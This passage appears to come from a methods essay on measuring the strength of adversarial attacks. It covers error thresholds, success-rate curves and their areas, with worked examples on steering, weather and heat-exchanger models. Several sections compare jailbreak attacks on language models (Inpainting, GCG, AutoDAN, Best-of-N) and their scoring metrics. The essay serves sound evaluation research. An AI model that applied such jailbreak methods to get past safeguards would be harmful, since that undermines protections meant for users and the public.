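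The meaning of a pixel threshold also depends on image size. *FlyingDrones* (2026), a benchmark that renders the same scenes at several resolutions, reports the shares of pixels with errors above 1, 3 and 5 pixels but warns against treating these thresholds as equally meaningful at every resolution. One pixel is about 0.21% of the width of a 480 × 270 image and 0.05% of the width of a 1920 × 1080 one. An attack could therefore appear stronger only because the evaluator used larger images.

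In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) based their threshold on rarity. They attacked Google's GenCast model by altering the observations two days before the forecast date to try to invent storms, heat waves and heavy rain at 100 populated places. Following what they describe as common practice in meteorology, they called weather extreme if its deviation from the expected value passed the 99th percentile. To calculate the threshold, they found the largest deviation in each year at each location, took the 99th percentile of these yearly maxima, and averaged the results over the globe.

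A threshold built this way has a recognisable meaning, and a forecast that crosses it might set off real warnings. Using a global average makes that meaning somewhat less clear, because temperatures vary less in the tropics than at high latitudes. A single worldwide threshold is probably too strict for Singapore and too lenient for Siberia. A separate threshold for each location would fix this.

Imgrund and colleagues then compare the mean deviation with the threshold. The mean exceeds the threshold for all three weather variables well within the attack's budget, but the mean doesn't measure the share of places where the attack succeeded. If the threshold were 12°C and an attack caused deviations of 4°C, 4°C, 4°C and 48°C at four places, the mean would be 15°C, but the attack would have succeeded at only one of them.

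Expert judgement can help set the threshold where no convention exists. Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019), in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, also used Udacity's driving images, and in one experiment they replaced the steering angle with three classes. Angles below −0.15 became "left", angles above 0.15 became "right", and the rest became "straight". They based the cut-offs on advice from domain experts and on a histogram of the angles, which showed 70% of the images in the middle class. With unrestricted perturbations, their attack could turn any class into any other.

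Dividing steering angles into classes makes success easy to define, but the error needed for success then depends on the starting angle. Moving an angle from 0.14 to 0.16 changes its class, while moving it from 0.16 to 0.90 does not, even though the second change should count for anyone concerned with the car's path.

### The model's ordinary error

An attack that shifts a model's output by no more than the model's usual error has not added much. This is a reason to set the threshold at, say, three times the model's RMSE on clean data. The evaluator can calculate this threshold before running any attack, and it works for tasks in which nobody knows what error would be harmful.

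Setting the threshold at a multiple of each model's RMSE gives less accurate models a more lenient test. Suppose one steering model has an RMSE of 0.05 and another has an RMSE of 0.15, and an attack shifts every prediction of both by 0.3. If the threshold is three times the RMSE, it is 0.15 for the first model and 0.45 for the second, so the attack succeeds on every input for the first and on none for the second. The second model looks robust because it is less accurate. For comparing models, it is safer to use one threshold for all of them, based on the RMSE of the least accurate model.

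Some papers divide the error under attack by the original error for each input. Chernikova and colleagues did this in their second experiment, which attacked the steering angle itself on 100 images. The squared error grew by a factor of 2.4 for the median image, by more than 20 for a tenth of the images, and by 69 at most. But the largest squared error in the set rose only from 0.002 to 0.014. The square roots of these are about 0.04 and 0.12, so no prediction can have moved by more than about 0.16.

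If the steering scales in this study and the one by Deng and colleagues match, as they appear to, an attack that multiplied the squared error by up to 69 would have had a success rate of zero at a threshold of 0.3. The attack was also designed to keep the perturbation very small, so a stronger version might have done better. An attack can achieve a high ratio by finding inputs on which the model was almost exactly right. An error that grows from 0.001 to 0.008 has a squared ratio of 64, while one that grows from 0.04 to 0.12 matters far more but has a squared ratio of only 9.

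Subtracting the error on the clean image avoids this problem. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) studies scratches on a camera cover that turn a car's headlights into streaks and so distort estimates of its distance. It calculates the relative depth error, (predicted − true) / true, for the attacked image and subtracts the same error for the clean one. If a car is 20 m away and the model estimates 22 m from the clean image and 26 m from the attacked one, the relative error rises from 10% to 30%, so the attack is responsible for 20 percentage points. A threshold of 25% would count this attack as a success if applied to the total error, but not if applied to the change.

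The choice of threshold can favour one direction of attack over another. Li and colleagues measure their 3 m shift from the vehicle's true path. Before any attack, the prediction model Trajectron++ placed vehicles in the nuScenes driving data an average of 1.31 m too far back. Attacks that pushed predictions backwards increased this average error to 3.21 m, a change of 1.9 m. Attacks that pushed predictions forwards had to overcome the bias first, so reaching an average of 3.13 m ahead of the true path took a change of 4.4 m. Reporting both as shifts of just over 3 m hides this difference.

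An object detector under attack may miss the car entirely, which leaves no output to measure and could be worse than misjudging the car's distance. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* counts such cases in a separate target loss rate. Leaving them out of the calculation could lower the score of a very effective attack.

### Closeness to the attacker's target

An attacker who wants a particular output succeeds when the distance from that output falls below the threshold, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds when the error exceeds it. The attacker's goal doesn't determine how close the output must be to the target, so the evaluator still needs one of the other grounds for choosing the threshold.

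A threshold on closeness to the target can also be too easy to meet if closeness is measured only in the region the attacker targeted. *FABLE* (2025) studies attacks on weather forecasts for a chosen region, and measures both the distance from the target forecast inside that region and the unwanted changes outside it. In one example near New York City, the best of many random perturbations came about as close to the target inside the region as the purpose-built attacks did, but it disrupted the rest of the map far more. A success threshold on the regional error alone might have counted all of these attacks as successes.

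The mean error is also uninformative when an attack stops at a goal. Li and colleagues' method looks for the smallest change to a vehicle's path that still passes the threshold. The resulting sideways shifts average between 2.01 m and 2.33 m for a threshold of 2 m, and the lengthwise shifts between 3.01 m and 3.21 m for a threshold of 3 m. Li and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that an attacker can control the outcome. But these averages mostly reflect the threshold, so the size of the perturbation would be a more informative measure of strength.

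### Thresholds that mislead

A threshold below the model's ordinary error can make a minor disturbance look like a complete success. Meng and colleagues, whose attacks on drowsiness estimates were described above, required a shift of 0.2. This was reasonable for models trained separately for each driver, which had an RMSE of 0.14 to 0.18. But when they tested models on people whose data was not used in training, the RMSE was 0.21 to 0.24 for both drowsiness and reaction time. On the drowsiness network in this group, the CW-R attack had a success rate of 100% but raised the RMSE only from 0.212 to 0.275, so estimates that were already poor became somewhat worse.

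The problem is more serious if the evaluator measures error from the true value. If that network's errors followed a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.212, about 35% of them would exceed 0.2 before any attack. The same calculation for Deng and colleagues' models and threshold gives less than 0.5%, although real errors probably have longer tails than a normal distribution. The evaluator can easily find the actual figure by counting successes on unaltered inputs, and it belongs beside the success rate whenever error is measured this way.

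A threshold can also be so low that every attack counts as a success or so high that none does. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, tested four models that predict pressure and flow in a heat exchanger of the kind used in nuclear engineering. Their attack changes a few of the model's 102 inputs, and they define the error as the size of the change in the prediction relative to the original prediction. The table gives the success rates on 310 test cases when the attacker may change three inputs.

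| Threshold | MIMONet | NOMAD | S-DeepONet | POD-DeepONet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 67.4% | 80.9% | 100% | 73.6% |
| 30% | 13.1% | 22.6% | 94.5% | 25.2% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 77.7% | 0% |

The four models look equally fragile at a threshold of 10%, but three of them look perfectly safe at 40%. Two of those three, MIMONet and POD-DeepONet, had errors as large as 38.3% and 37.0% under attack across all the budgets tested, compared with about 1.5% for all four models without an attack. Whether a 38% error is acceptable in a heat exchanger is an engineering judgment, and it can't be made from a success rate of zero, which only shows that no error passed the threshold.

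Roy and colleagues use 30% as their main threshold. It distinguishes the models from one another and the attack from chance, since random changes of the same kind passed it in at most 8.7% of cases. But these differences don't show that the threshold matters to the plant's operator.

Choosing the threshold after seeing the results is harder to detect, because the chosen value can look reasonable. For example, suppose a researcher compares a new attack with an old one on ten steering images. The new attack causes an error of 0.32 on six images and 0.05 on four. The old one causes an error of 0.28 on nine and 0.05 on one. At a threshold of 0.3, the new attack has a success rate of 60% and the old one 0%. At 0.25, the new attack still has 60%, but the old one has 90%. Readers would accept either threshold, so a researcher who has already seen the errors can pick the one that gives the result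 they want.

In the heat exchanger results, the ranking of models also depends on the threshold. When the attacker may change only one input, attacks on S-DeepONet have the lowest success rate of the four models at a threshold of 20% (51.9%) but the second highest at 30% (17.1%). Someone promoting S-DeepONet could quote only the first figure and call the model the most robust of the four. The same selective reporting is possible with cut-offs on the judge scores used for language models.

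Deng and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.3 after plotting the success rates, and this choice probably widened the gap between IT-FGSM and the four strong attacks. A lower threshold could have raised IT-FGSM's success rate well above 36%, while it could hardly have raised the strong attacks' average, which was already 98%. But the researchers also published the plot, so readers can see the effect of other thresholds.

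The simplest protection is to write down the threshold and the reason for it before running the attacks. If the reason supports a range of thresholds, as lane width does, reporting the success rate at both ends shows whether the ranking of attacks depends on the choice. A plot of the success rate at every threshold shows where the ranking changes.

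## Success rate across all thresholds

To draw the success-rate curve, an evaluator sorts the saved per-input errors from smallest to largest. The curve starts at 100%, or lower if some errors are zero. It drops by 1/n each time δ reaches an input's error, stays flat in between, and reaches zero at the largest error. If three inputs have the same error, the curve drops by 3/n in one step.

In the ten-image steering example, attack A's curve has two steps, a large one at 1° and a small one at 91°. Attack B's curve has a single step at 10°.

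The height of the curve at any δ is the success rate for that threshold, and the curve passes 50% at the median error. A steep stretch means many inputs have errors of about that size, so a small change in the threshold changes the success rate a lot. Attacks that stop once the error reaches a goal, like the one Li and colleagues ran against trajectory prediction, should produce a steep drop just past the goal. Moving the threshold within a flat stretch doesn't change the success rate. A long, low tail on the right, like A's, comes from a few inputs with errors far larger than the rest.

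Bi and Bennett (2003), in *Regression Error Characteristic Curves*, introduced an upside-down version of this plot for comparing regression models. It shows the share of predictions that fall within each error tolerance. They cut off the horizontal axis at the largest error of a model that always predicts the average, because otherwise one very bad model squeezes the curves of all the good ones into a corner. Cutting the axis is riskier for attacks, since the missing part may contain the outliers. A logarithmic axis keeps everything visible, but areas on the plot then lose the meaning described next.

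### The mean as an area

If no error is negative, the area under the success-rate curve equals the mean error. To see why, take a single input with error e. Its own curve has a height of 1 until δ reaches e and a height of 0 afterwards, so it encloses a rectangle of width e and height 1, whose area is e. The curve for n inputs is the average of n such curves, so its area is the average of the n errors:

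∫₀^∞ SR(δ) dδ = (1/n) × sum of eᵢ = mean error.

For attack A, the area is 1° at full height plus 90° at a height of 10%, or 1 + 9 = 10°. Attack B has the same area, from 10° at full height. Nine-tenths of A's area lies under the low tail, so a long enough tail can enclose most of the area even if it is hardly visible on the plot.

The area equals the mean error exactly only when the curve is drawn in steps. Bi and Bennett joined their points with straight lines, which cut the corners off the steps. For one model of industrial data, they got an area of 0.2209, while the mean absolute error was 0.2215.

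The mean squared error is an area too, but a weighted one. An error e contributes e², which is the integral of 2δ from 0 to e, so

mean squared error = ∫₀^∞ 2δ × SR(δ) dδ.

A success at a threshold of 50° therefore counts ten times as much as one at 5°. For A, the integral is 1 + 0.1 × (91² − 1²) = 829, which equals the mean of the ten squared errors.

Signed errors need two curves, one for each direction:

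signed mean = ∫₀^∞ (share of inputs with eᵢ > δ) dδ − ∫₀^∞ (share with eᵢ < −δ) dδ.

A positive error adds its size to the first area and nothing to the second, while a negative error does the reverse. For example, an attack meant to steer a car to the right might move seven predictions 6° to the right and three predictions 4° to the left. The first curve is then 70% for thresholds up to 6°, so its area is 4.2°. The second is 30% up to 4°, so its area is 1.2°. The signed mean is the difference between the areas, 3°, and the mean absolute error is their sum, 5.4°.

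### What a mean implies about success rates

The curve never rises, so everywhere to the left of δ it is at least as high as it is at δ. A rectangle of width δ and height SR(δ) therefore fits underneath it, and the area of the rectangle can't exceed the mean:

δ × SR(δ) ≤ mean error, or SR(δ) ≤ mean error / δ.

This is Markov's inequality. Readers can use it to check a claim when a paper gives only the mean. If an attack's mean error is 10°, at most 20% of its errors can exceed 50°. The true figures are 10% for A and 0% for B. At a threshold of 5° the limit is 200%, which is uninformative because no success rate can exceed 100%. At a threshold just below 10°, B succeeds on every input and the limit is only slightly above 100%, so no tighter bound can hold for all attacks with the same mean.

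Rearranging the inequality gives a minimum for the mean error, and using success rates at several thresholds gives a higher minimum. The heat-exchanger results of Roy and colleagues, given above, cover thresholds of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Within each interval of 10 percentage points, the success-rate curve lies between its heights at the two ends. For MIMONet, the lower heights give a total area of 10 + 6.7 + 1.3 + 0, or about 18%, and the upper heights give 28%, so the mean error lies between those figures. The same calculation puts the mean at 37% or more for S-DeepONet, and at no more than about 30% for NOMAD and POD-DeepONet. S-DeepONet therefore has the highest mean error of the four, but the ranges for the other three overlap too much to rank them.

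### Areas presented as independent of the threshold

Since any single threshold is open to challenge, one alternative is to average over all of them. *Echofilter* (2022), which describes a model that draws boundary lines on sonar recordings from tidal streams, considers doing this because its estimate that users could tolerate an error of 0.5 to 1 metre is only a guess. The paper notes that the area over all possible tolerances is exactly the mean absolute error, which it already reports.

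The same thing happens with judge scores. If every score lies between 0 and 1, the curve ends at 1, and the area under it is both the average success rate over all thresholds and the mean score. *One Attack to Fool Them All* plots success rates for two attacks on 19 models at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. If each curve were extended to the full range from 0 to 1, the area under it would equal the average similarity, which the paper reports separately.

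*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) reports the area as a check on its choice of threshold. It compares six attacks on six language models, using 100 harmful requests and counting a judge score above 0.5 as a success. Its own attack, Inpainting, has the largest area on all six models, and the paper concludes that its findings are independent of the threshold. The areas show that Inpainting has the highest mean score, but another attack could still be ahead at some thresholds, especially where the areas are close, as on Phi 4 Mini (88.8% for Inpainting and 87.8% for the GCG attack). This is much less likely on the model most resistant to attack, where Inpainting leads by 65.9% to 6.2%.

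Further down the ranking, the threshold clearly matters. These are four of the results for the model Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Attack | Success rate at 0.5 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Inpainting | 100% | 92.1% |
| Best-of-N | 100% | 82.4% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 89.6% |
| GCG | 96% | 87.9% |

Best-of-N, which makes thousands of random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of a request, ties for first place by success rate and comes fourth by area. It has a higher success rate than AutoDAN at a threshold of 0.5 but a smaller area, so AutoDAN must have the higher success rate at some other thresholds. AutoDAN fails on three requests, but its 97 successes have an average score of at least 0.91, compared with 0.82 for Best-of-N.

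A single outlier can't dominate the mean of a bounded score, but many low scores can still add up to a large mean. On a version of Llama 3 trained to resist attacks with a method called Circuit Breakers, GCG succeeded on 8% of requests and had an area of 21.2%. The successes contributed at most 8 points of that area, because no response can score above 1. At least 13 points, more than 60% of the total, came from responses that count as failures under the paper's threshold. Whether they should add to the measure depends on what a score of 0.3 means in practice, which the threshold was meant to settle.

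*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure called Expected Volume Under the Surface (EVUS), which averages the success rate over the number of tries, n, as well as the threshold. The number of tries matters because an attacker can usually try several prompts. By the area identity, the success rate for n tries, averaged over thresholds, equals the expected best score among n responses, so EVUS is the mean of these expected best scores over n.

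In one of the paper's examples, four responses score 0.51, 0, 0 and 0. A random draw of n of them includes the 0.51 with probability n/4, so the expected best scores for one to four tries are 0.1275, 0.255, 0.3825 and 0.51. The average of these, 0.319, is the set's EVUS. Four responses that all score 0.49 have an EVUS of 0.49. At a threshold of 0.5 with four tries, the first set has a success rate of 100% and the second has 0%, which seems a poor description of the two sets because the second set's scores are mostly higher.

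EVUS distinguishes such cases, but like any average it can give similar values to very different attacks. In Limbach and colleagues' calculations for up to 1,024 tries, an attack that gets a response scoring 0.25 one time in ten has an EVUS of 0.248, while one that gets a response scoring 0.75 one time in a thousand has an EVUS of 0.281. Someone worried only about seriously harmful answers would want the first attack to score zero.

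EVUS also has a flaw they find in the success rate. When the attacker has many tries, a judge's occasional mistakes look like successes. If the judge wrongly gives 1% of a completely harmless model's responses a score of 0.9 and the rest 0, their formula gives an EVUS of about 0.81. They used EVUS during development but chose a success rate with a strict threshold of 0.8 for their main results.

### When one curve lies above another

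One attack dominates another if its success rate is at least as high at every threshold and higher at some threshold. Its mean error is then higher, because its curve encloses more area, and its median error can't be lower. For two attacks on the same number of inputs, the first dominates if, with both lists of errors sorted in the same order, each of its errors is at least as large as the other's at the same rank and at least one is larger.

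Squaring the errors changes the shape of the curves but not which one is higher, so a curve that dominates for squared error also dominates for absolute error, as Bi and Bennett note. So when one attack dominates another, neither the choice between the two averages nor the choice of threshold can reverse their ranking. The dominant attack can still do less damage on some inputs. For example, an attack with errors of 5° and 1° on two images dominates one with errors of 1° and 4°, but is weaker on the second image.

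When two attacks' success rate curves cross, neither attack is stronger at every threshold. Suppose attack C causes errors of 1°, 2°, 3°, 12° and 32° on five images, and attack D causes errors of 6°, 7°, 8°, 9° and 10°. C's mean error is 10° and D's is 8°.

| Threshold δ | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 100% | 100% |
| 5° | 40% | 100% |
| 8.5° | 40% | 40% |
| 9.5° | 40% | 20% |
| 20° | 20% | 0% |

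D has the higher success rate at thresholds from 1° to 8°, and C has the higher rate from 9° to 32°. The area between the curves is 3° where D leads and 5° where C leads, so C's mean error is 2° higher. C's advantage at high thresholds is smaller than D's at low ones, but it extends over a wider range. For attacks A and B from the earlier example, both areas are 8.1°, so their means tie.

As with A and B, the ranking of C and D depends on which errors matter. D is stronger if a car can tolerate an error of 4° but not 6°, and C is stronger if only errors above 15° cause accidents. Evaluators often know the threshold only roughly, but they can still rank two attacks if one has the higher success rate at every plausible threshold.

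An evaluator can also treat all errors beyond some size as equally bad and count them at that size. The resulting capped mean is the area under the curve to the left of the cap. With a cap of 12°, C's capped mean is 6° and D's is still 8°. C overtakes D only if the cap is above 22°, so ranking C first on the mean depends on treating a 32° error as worse than a 22° error.

The largest vertical gap between two curves shows how much the choice of threshold could matter. For C and D, it is 60 percentage points, at any threshold from 3° up to 6°. Statisticians use the same gap in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Bi and Bennett suggest for judging whether two models' errors follow the same distribution. Curves for real attacks on driving models also cross, so the problem occurs in practice as well as in invented examples.

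### From optimisation software to machine learning

Developers of optimisation software faced the same difficulty earlier. Their programs, called solvers, search for the best solution to a mathematical problem, and a benchmark records how long each solver takes on each problem. Dolan and Moré (2002), in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, objected that a few very hard problems can dominate the average time. They also objected that researchers, to keep averages comparable, had to discard every problem on which any solver failed, which penalised the most reliable solvers. For example, one solver might take 1 second on each of nine problems and fail on the tenth, while another takes 2 seconds on each of the nine and 100 seconds on the tenth. Discarding the tenth problem makes the first solver look twice as fast and hides its failure. Assigning a penalty time to failures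 avoids this, but the size of the penalty is arbitrary.

Dolan and Moré proposed dividing each solver's time on a problem by the fastest solver's time on it. A solver's performance profile is the share of problems on which this ratio is at most τ, plotted for every τ from 1 upwards. The height at τ = 1 is the share of problems on which the solver was fastest. A failure does not count as within any factor of the best time, so the curve eventually levels off at the share of problems the solver solved.

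Evaluators of attacks can treat failures the same way. If an object detector misses the car in 5 of 100 attacked images, the evaluator can count those five as exceeding every threshold, and the success-rate curve will level off at 5% instead of reaching zero. To compute a mean error, the evaluator would have to make up an error for each missed car.

Dolan and Moré also proved that changing the result on one of n problems moves a solver's profile by at most 1/n at any point. The success-rate curve has the same property. If attack A's outlier grew from 91° to 910°, its curve would rise by 10 percentage points between those two values and stay the same everywhere else. Its mean would rise from 10° to 91.9°.

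In their main case study, on control and estimation problems, the profiles of three solvers crossed, and each was highest over some range of τ. LOQO was fastest on 61% of the problems. LOQO and MINOS each solved about 70% within a factor of 4 of the best time. SNOPT was fastest less often than either but eventually solved over 90%.

Because the ratios depend on the best solver for each problem, adding a solver can change how the others compare. *Nested Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software* (2018) reports a warning from Gould and Scott that profiles of more than two solvers identify the best one but don't necessarily rank the rest. For example, if X is faster than Y on two problems out of three, and a new solver Z beats both of them on only those two problems, then Y has one win and X has none.

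*Benchmarking Derivative-Free Optimization Algorithms* (Moré and Wild, 2008) avoids this with data profiles, which replace the ratio with the computation each solver used, scaled by the size of the problem. A solver's data profile does not depend on the other solvers. The success-rate curve is closer to a data profile, since it uses each attack's own errors, and adding a third attack to the plot does not change the first two curves.

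Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, brought performance profiles to algorithms that learn by trial and error, often by playing Atari video games. They rescale each game's score so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1, then plot the share of training runs that score above each value. This is the success-rate curve with scores in place of errors. They note that the area under the curve equals the mean when no score is negative. An algorithm that plays worse than random has a negative score, so calculating its mean requires the signed version of the area.

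Agarwal and colleagues found that with many tasks, one profile rarely lies entirely above another, and profiles often cross at several points. For instance, the algorithm IQN seemed better than Rainbow at scores of 2 and above but worse below that. They recommend two summaries, both of which are areas on the plot. The interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs, is the area between the heights of 25% and 75%, divided by one half. The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a score of 1, counting scores above 1 as 1, so a huge score on one game can't offset poor results on others. Its counterpart for attacks is the capped mean.

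AlgoPerf, a benchmark for the algorithms that train neural networks, scores each algorithm by the area under its profile, scaled so that an algorithm that is fastest on every task scores 1 (*Accelerating Neural Network Training*, 2025). The profile covers a range of time ratios, but each task still has a fixed performance target that the algorithm must reach. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues varied these targets in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026). Making every target 12% easier moved one version of the algorithm Muon from sixth place to first, apparently because it had been narrowly missing several of them. The scores changed less than the rankings. The same percentage change also made some tasks much easier than others. With targets 10% easier, a baseline algorithm needed about 5% of its original time on one task and 75% on another.

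The area thus no longer depended on one cut-off but still depended on another. The same applies to attacks, since each success-rate curve holds for a single budget ε, and two attacks may rank differently at 4/255 and 16/255.

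## Worked comparison: six attacks on driving models

Zhang and colleagues ran six attacks on three driving models and reported both a mean error and success rates at four thresholds. Their study, first published in *IEEE Transactions on Reliability* in 2024, introduced one of the six, UniAda, and found it the strongest by almost every figure. The ranking of the other five depends on the measure, and the published tables are detailed enough to work out why.

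### Models, videos and attacks

Two of the models, CILRS and CILR, learned to drive by imitating an expert in the CARLA simulator. They share a basic design, but CILRS also learns to predict the car's speed. The third, MotionTransformer, comes from *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction* (Oinar and Kim, 2022). It learned from Udacity's recordings of real driving and combines camera frames with optical-flow images. All three models output a steering angle and a control for speed, which Zhang and colleagues converted to degrees and km/h.

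The researchers attacked CILRS and CILR on seven simulated videos and MotionTransformer on seven real ones. The videos have only 15 to 66 frames each, 436 in total. *Controlling Steering Angle for Cooperative Self-driving Vehicles* (Valiente, Zaman and colleagues, 2019) gives the rate of Udacity's camera as about 20 frames per second, so the three Udacity videos probably last around a second each.

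UniAda computes one perturbation for a whole video and adds it to every frame. It targets steering and speed together, and during the search it shifts weight towards whichever control is less disturbed so far. UniEqual is the same attack with fixed, equal weights. DeepManeuver and DeepBillboard also use one perturbation per video but target only the steering. Perturbation Attack and the one-step method FGSM compute a new perturbation for each frame and target both controls. All six attacks could change pixel values by at most 2 on the 0 to 255 scale for simulated videos and 5 for real ones.

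The attacks always aimed to make the car steer right and speed up. Zhang and colleagues used the signed mean error instead of absolute or squared errors to penalise attacks that push the wrong way. Their success rate also uses the signed error, but a frame where the attack pushes the steering left counts as a failure, the same as a frame where the steering does not change.

The UniAda paper explains why it reports both mean error and success rate. The mean shows an attack's average strength, but outliers can bias it and it may not represent most frames. The success rate shows the share of frames the attack affects. The paper treats this as a measure of universality, although UniAda fits its perturbation to the same frames used to calculate the success rate.

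The pairing is older than UniAda. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBillboard*, paired the mean angle error, as a measure of "strength", with the share of frames above a threshold, as a measure of "possibility". They derived a threshold from the distance by which the car would leave its path:

distance = speed × time × sin(angle error).

A steering error of 16.24° moves a car travelling at 40 mph one metre off its path in 0.2 seconds. The tests with real billboards relied mainly on the share of frames, because it reflects how many steering decisions would be unacceptable.

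Zhang and colleagues used thresholds of 3.5°, 14°, 21° and 28° to show how performance changes with the size of the error. These values probably come from the CARLA simulator's steering scale, which runs from −1 to 1. The *Measurements* page of CARLA's documentation gives the default car a maximum steering angle of 70°, so the thresholds are 0.05, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on that scale. By the DeepBillboard formula, at the same speed and over the same 0.2 seconds, they correspond to sideways deviations of about 0.2, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.7 metres. A real car would deviate less, because the formula assumes that the car instantly travels in the direction of the steering error.

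### Mean errors and success rates

These are the steering results for CILRS, averaged over the seven simulated videos:

| Attack | Mean error | Above 3.5° | Above 14° | Above 21° | Above 28° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAda | 29.2° | 96.3% | 89.5% | 76.5% | 45.4% |
| DeepManeuver | 22.6° | 87.6% | 67.2% | 52.5% | 38.9% |
| UniEqual | 22.2° | 83.4% | 57.9% | 48.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepBillboard | 20.1° | 83.3% | 48.8% | 45.6% | 34.3% |
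| Perturbation Attack | 16.6° | 86.2% | 54.6% | 24.3% | 15.1% |
| FGSM | 1.0° | 4.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

And these are the results for MotionTransformer on the seven real videos:

| Attack | Mean error | Above 3.5° | Above 14° | Above 21° | Above 28° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAda | 3.54° | 33.5% | 12.3% | 8.34% | 5.34% |
| UniEqual | 3.08° | 32.0% | 11.6% | 8.06% | 6.02% |
| Perturbation Attack | 2.69° | 30.7% | 11.9% | 7.68% | 5.38% |
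| DeepBillboard | 1.13° | 28.2% | 11.2% | 8.32% | 6.02% |
| FGSM | 1.10° | 9.89% | 3.67% | 0.79% | 0% |
| DeepManeuver | 0.61° | 27.9% | 11.2% | 8.32% | 5.34% |

The results for CILR were similar to those for CILRS. UniAda had a mean steering error of 25.6°, followed by UniEqual (22.6°), DeepManeuver (17.0°), DeepBillboard (15.9°), Perturbation Attack (13.3°) and FGSM (0.7°).

UniAda also had the largest mean effect on speed, at 22.3 km/h on CILRS, 19.6 km/h on CILR and 11.0 km/h on MotionTransformer. Its lead over UniEqual was small on CILRS (0.4 km/h) but large on MotionTransformer (9.87 km/h). On CILRS, the full attack, which targets both speed and steering, also caused a larger mean steering error (29.2°) than a version of UniAda that targeted only steering (23.7°).

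Zhang and colleagues report that UniAda had the best success rate in 23 of 24 comparisons with the four attacks from earlier work. The comparisons cover both controls on all three models, with four thresholds for each. One of the 23 is a tie at zero, because no attack raised MotionTransformer's speed by more than 32.2 km/h. UniAda lost only on MotionTransformer's steering at the 28° threshold, where its success rate was 5.34% and DeepBillboard's was 6.02%. One frame in one of the 21-frame videos would contribute the same 0.68 percentage points to the average.

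The averages give every video equal weight, so a frame in an 18-frame video counts for more than a frame in a 66-frame video. Weighting every frame equally would change UniAda's mean steering error from 29.2° to 30.6° on CILRS and from 3.54° to 3.40° on MotionTransformer. The percentages below, called shares of frames for simplicity, are averages of each video's share.

### Breadth

The calculations from here on are not in the paper but use its published averages.

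On CILRS, UniAda's mean of 29.2° fairly describes the shift in a typical frame. The attack moved 89.5% of frames by more than 14°, and the median shift was between 21° and 28°. On MotionTransformer, only 33.5% of frames moved more than 3.5° to the right, so about two-thirds of frames did not reach the mean of 3.54°.

The two models' steering angles are probably not comparable either. CARLA's 70° is the maximum angle of the car's front wheels, while Valiente and colleagues say the Udacity data records the angle of the steering wheel. In an ordinary car, the steering wheel turns about 15° for each degree the front wheels turn. If Zhang and colleagues did not correct for this, a 14° error on MotionTransformer would turn the car's front wheels by only about 1°, and using the same thresholds for all three models would make the test far easier for attacks on MotionTransformer.

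Comparing each shift with the model's ordinary error avoids the problem of units. CILRS had a mean squared error of 0.0002 on validation data, with angles in radians, or an RMSE of about 0.8°. UniAda shifted its steering by about 36 times that on average. MotionTransformer had a mean squared error of 0.0020, or an RMSE of about 2.6°, and Oinar and Kim found slightly higher RMSEs on their two test sets, 0.061 and 0.063 radians, or about 3.5° and 3.6°. UniAda therefore shifted MotionTransformer's steering, on average, by about as much as the model's ordinary error.

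Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attacks had less effect on MotionTransformer because they altered only the camera frames and left the optical-flow images unchanged. That may be part of the explanation, but the same UniAda perturbations raised the model's speed output by more than 4.6 km/h on 83.7% of frames. The attack affected speed on a much larger share of frames than steering, and calling it "effective on MotionTransformer" would hide that difference.

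### Concentration

The success rates also put a minimum on how much of the mean comes from the frames with large errors. On MotionTransformer, UniAda moved 12.3% of frames by more than 14°, and each of these contributed at least 14°. The 8.34% that passed 21° contributed at least 7° more, and the 5.34% that passed 28° at least another 7°. Averaged over all frames, that comes to

14 × 0.123 + 7 × 0.0834 + 7 × 0.0534 = 2.68°.

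This minimum is part of the area under the success-rate curve and equals 76% of the net mean of 3.54°. The other 87.7% of frames therefore moved right by less than 1° on average, net of any leftward movement. Including the frames that moved between 3.5° and 14° raises the minimum to 3.42°, so the remaining two-thirds averaged at most about 0.2°.

On CILRS, the frames above 14° also account for at least 72% of UniAda's mean, which is unsurprising because they make up nearly 90% of all frames.

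The errors on MotionTransformer are concentrated in a few videos as well. The table gives the mean steering error for three of the attacks:

| Video | UniAda | DeepManeuver | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave Curve1 | 7.25° | 1.54° | 0.94° |
| Dave Straight1 | 1.01° | −0.01° | −0.08° |
| Udacity Straight1 | 8.15° | 7.47° | 4.51° |
| Udacity Straight2 | 2.75° | −0.25° | 0.14° |
| Udacity Curve1 | 1.97° | −3.09° | 0.83° |
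| Kitti Curve1 | 2.90° | 2.76° | 0.84° |
| Kitti Straight1 | 0.74° | −4.16° | 0.54° |
| Average | 3.54° | 0.61° | 1.10° |

Two videos, Dave Curve1 and Udacity Straight1, account for 62% of UniAda's total error. Without them, its mean error would be 1.87°. On CILRS, the two videos with the largest errors account for 40% of UniAda's total. If all seven videos had equal errors, any two would account for 29%.

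Udacity Straight1, in which the car stops for a white SUV, produced the largest mean steering error for all six attacks. Five of the errors were between 7.31° and 8.15°, which is surprisingly close for attacks that work in different ways. The success rates of these five attacks are also close at every threshold. MotionTransformer may be unstable on certain frames, so that almost any well-designed attack shifts its predictions. Random noise of the same size would help test this, but none of the six attacks is a noise control.

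### Two attacks whose curves cross

On CILRS, Perturbation Attack has a higher success rate than DeepBillboard at 3.5° (86.2% against 83.3%) and 14° (54.6% against 48.8%). DeepBillboard has a much higher success rate at 21° (45.6% against 24.3%) and 28° (34.3% against 15.1%), and a higher mean error (20.1° against 16.6°).

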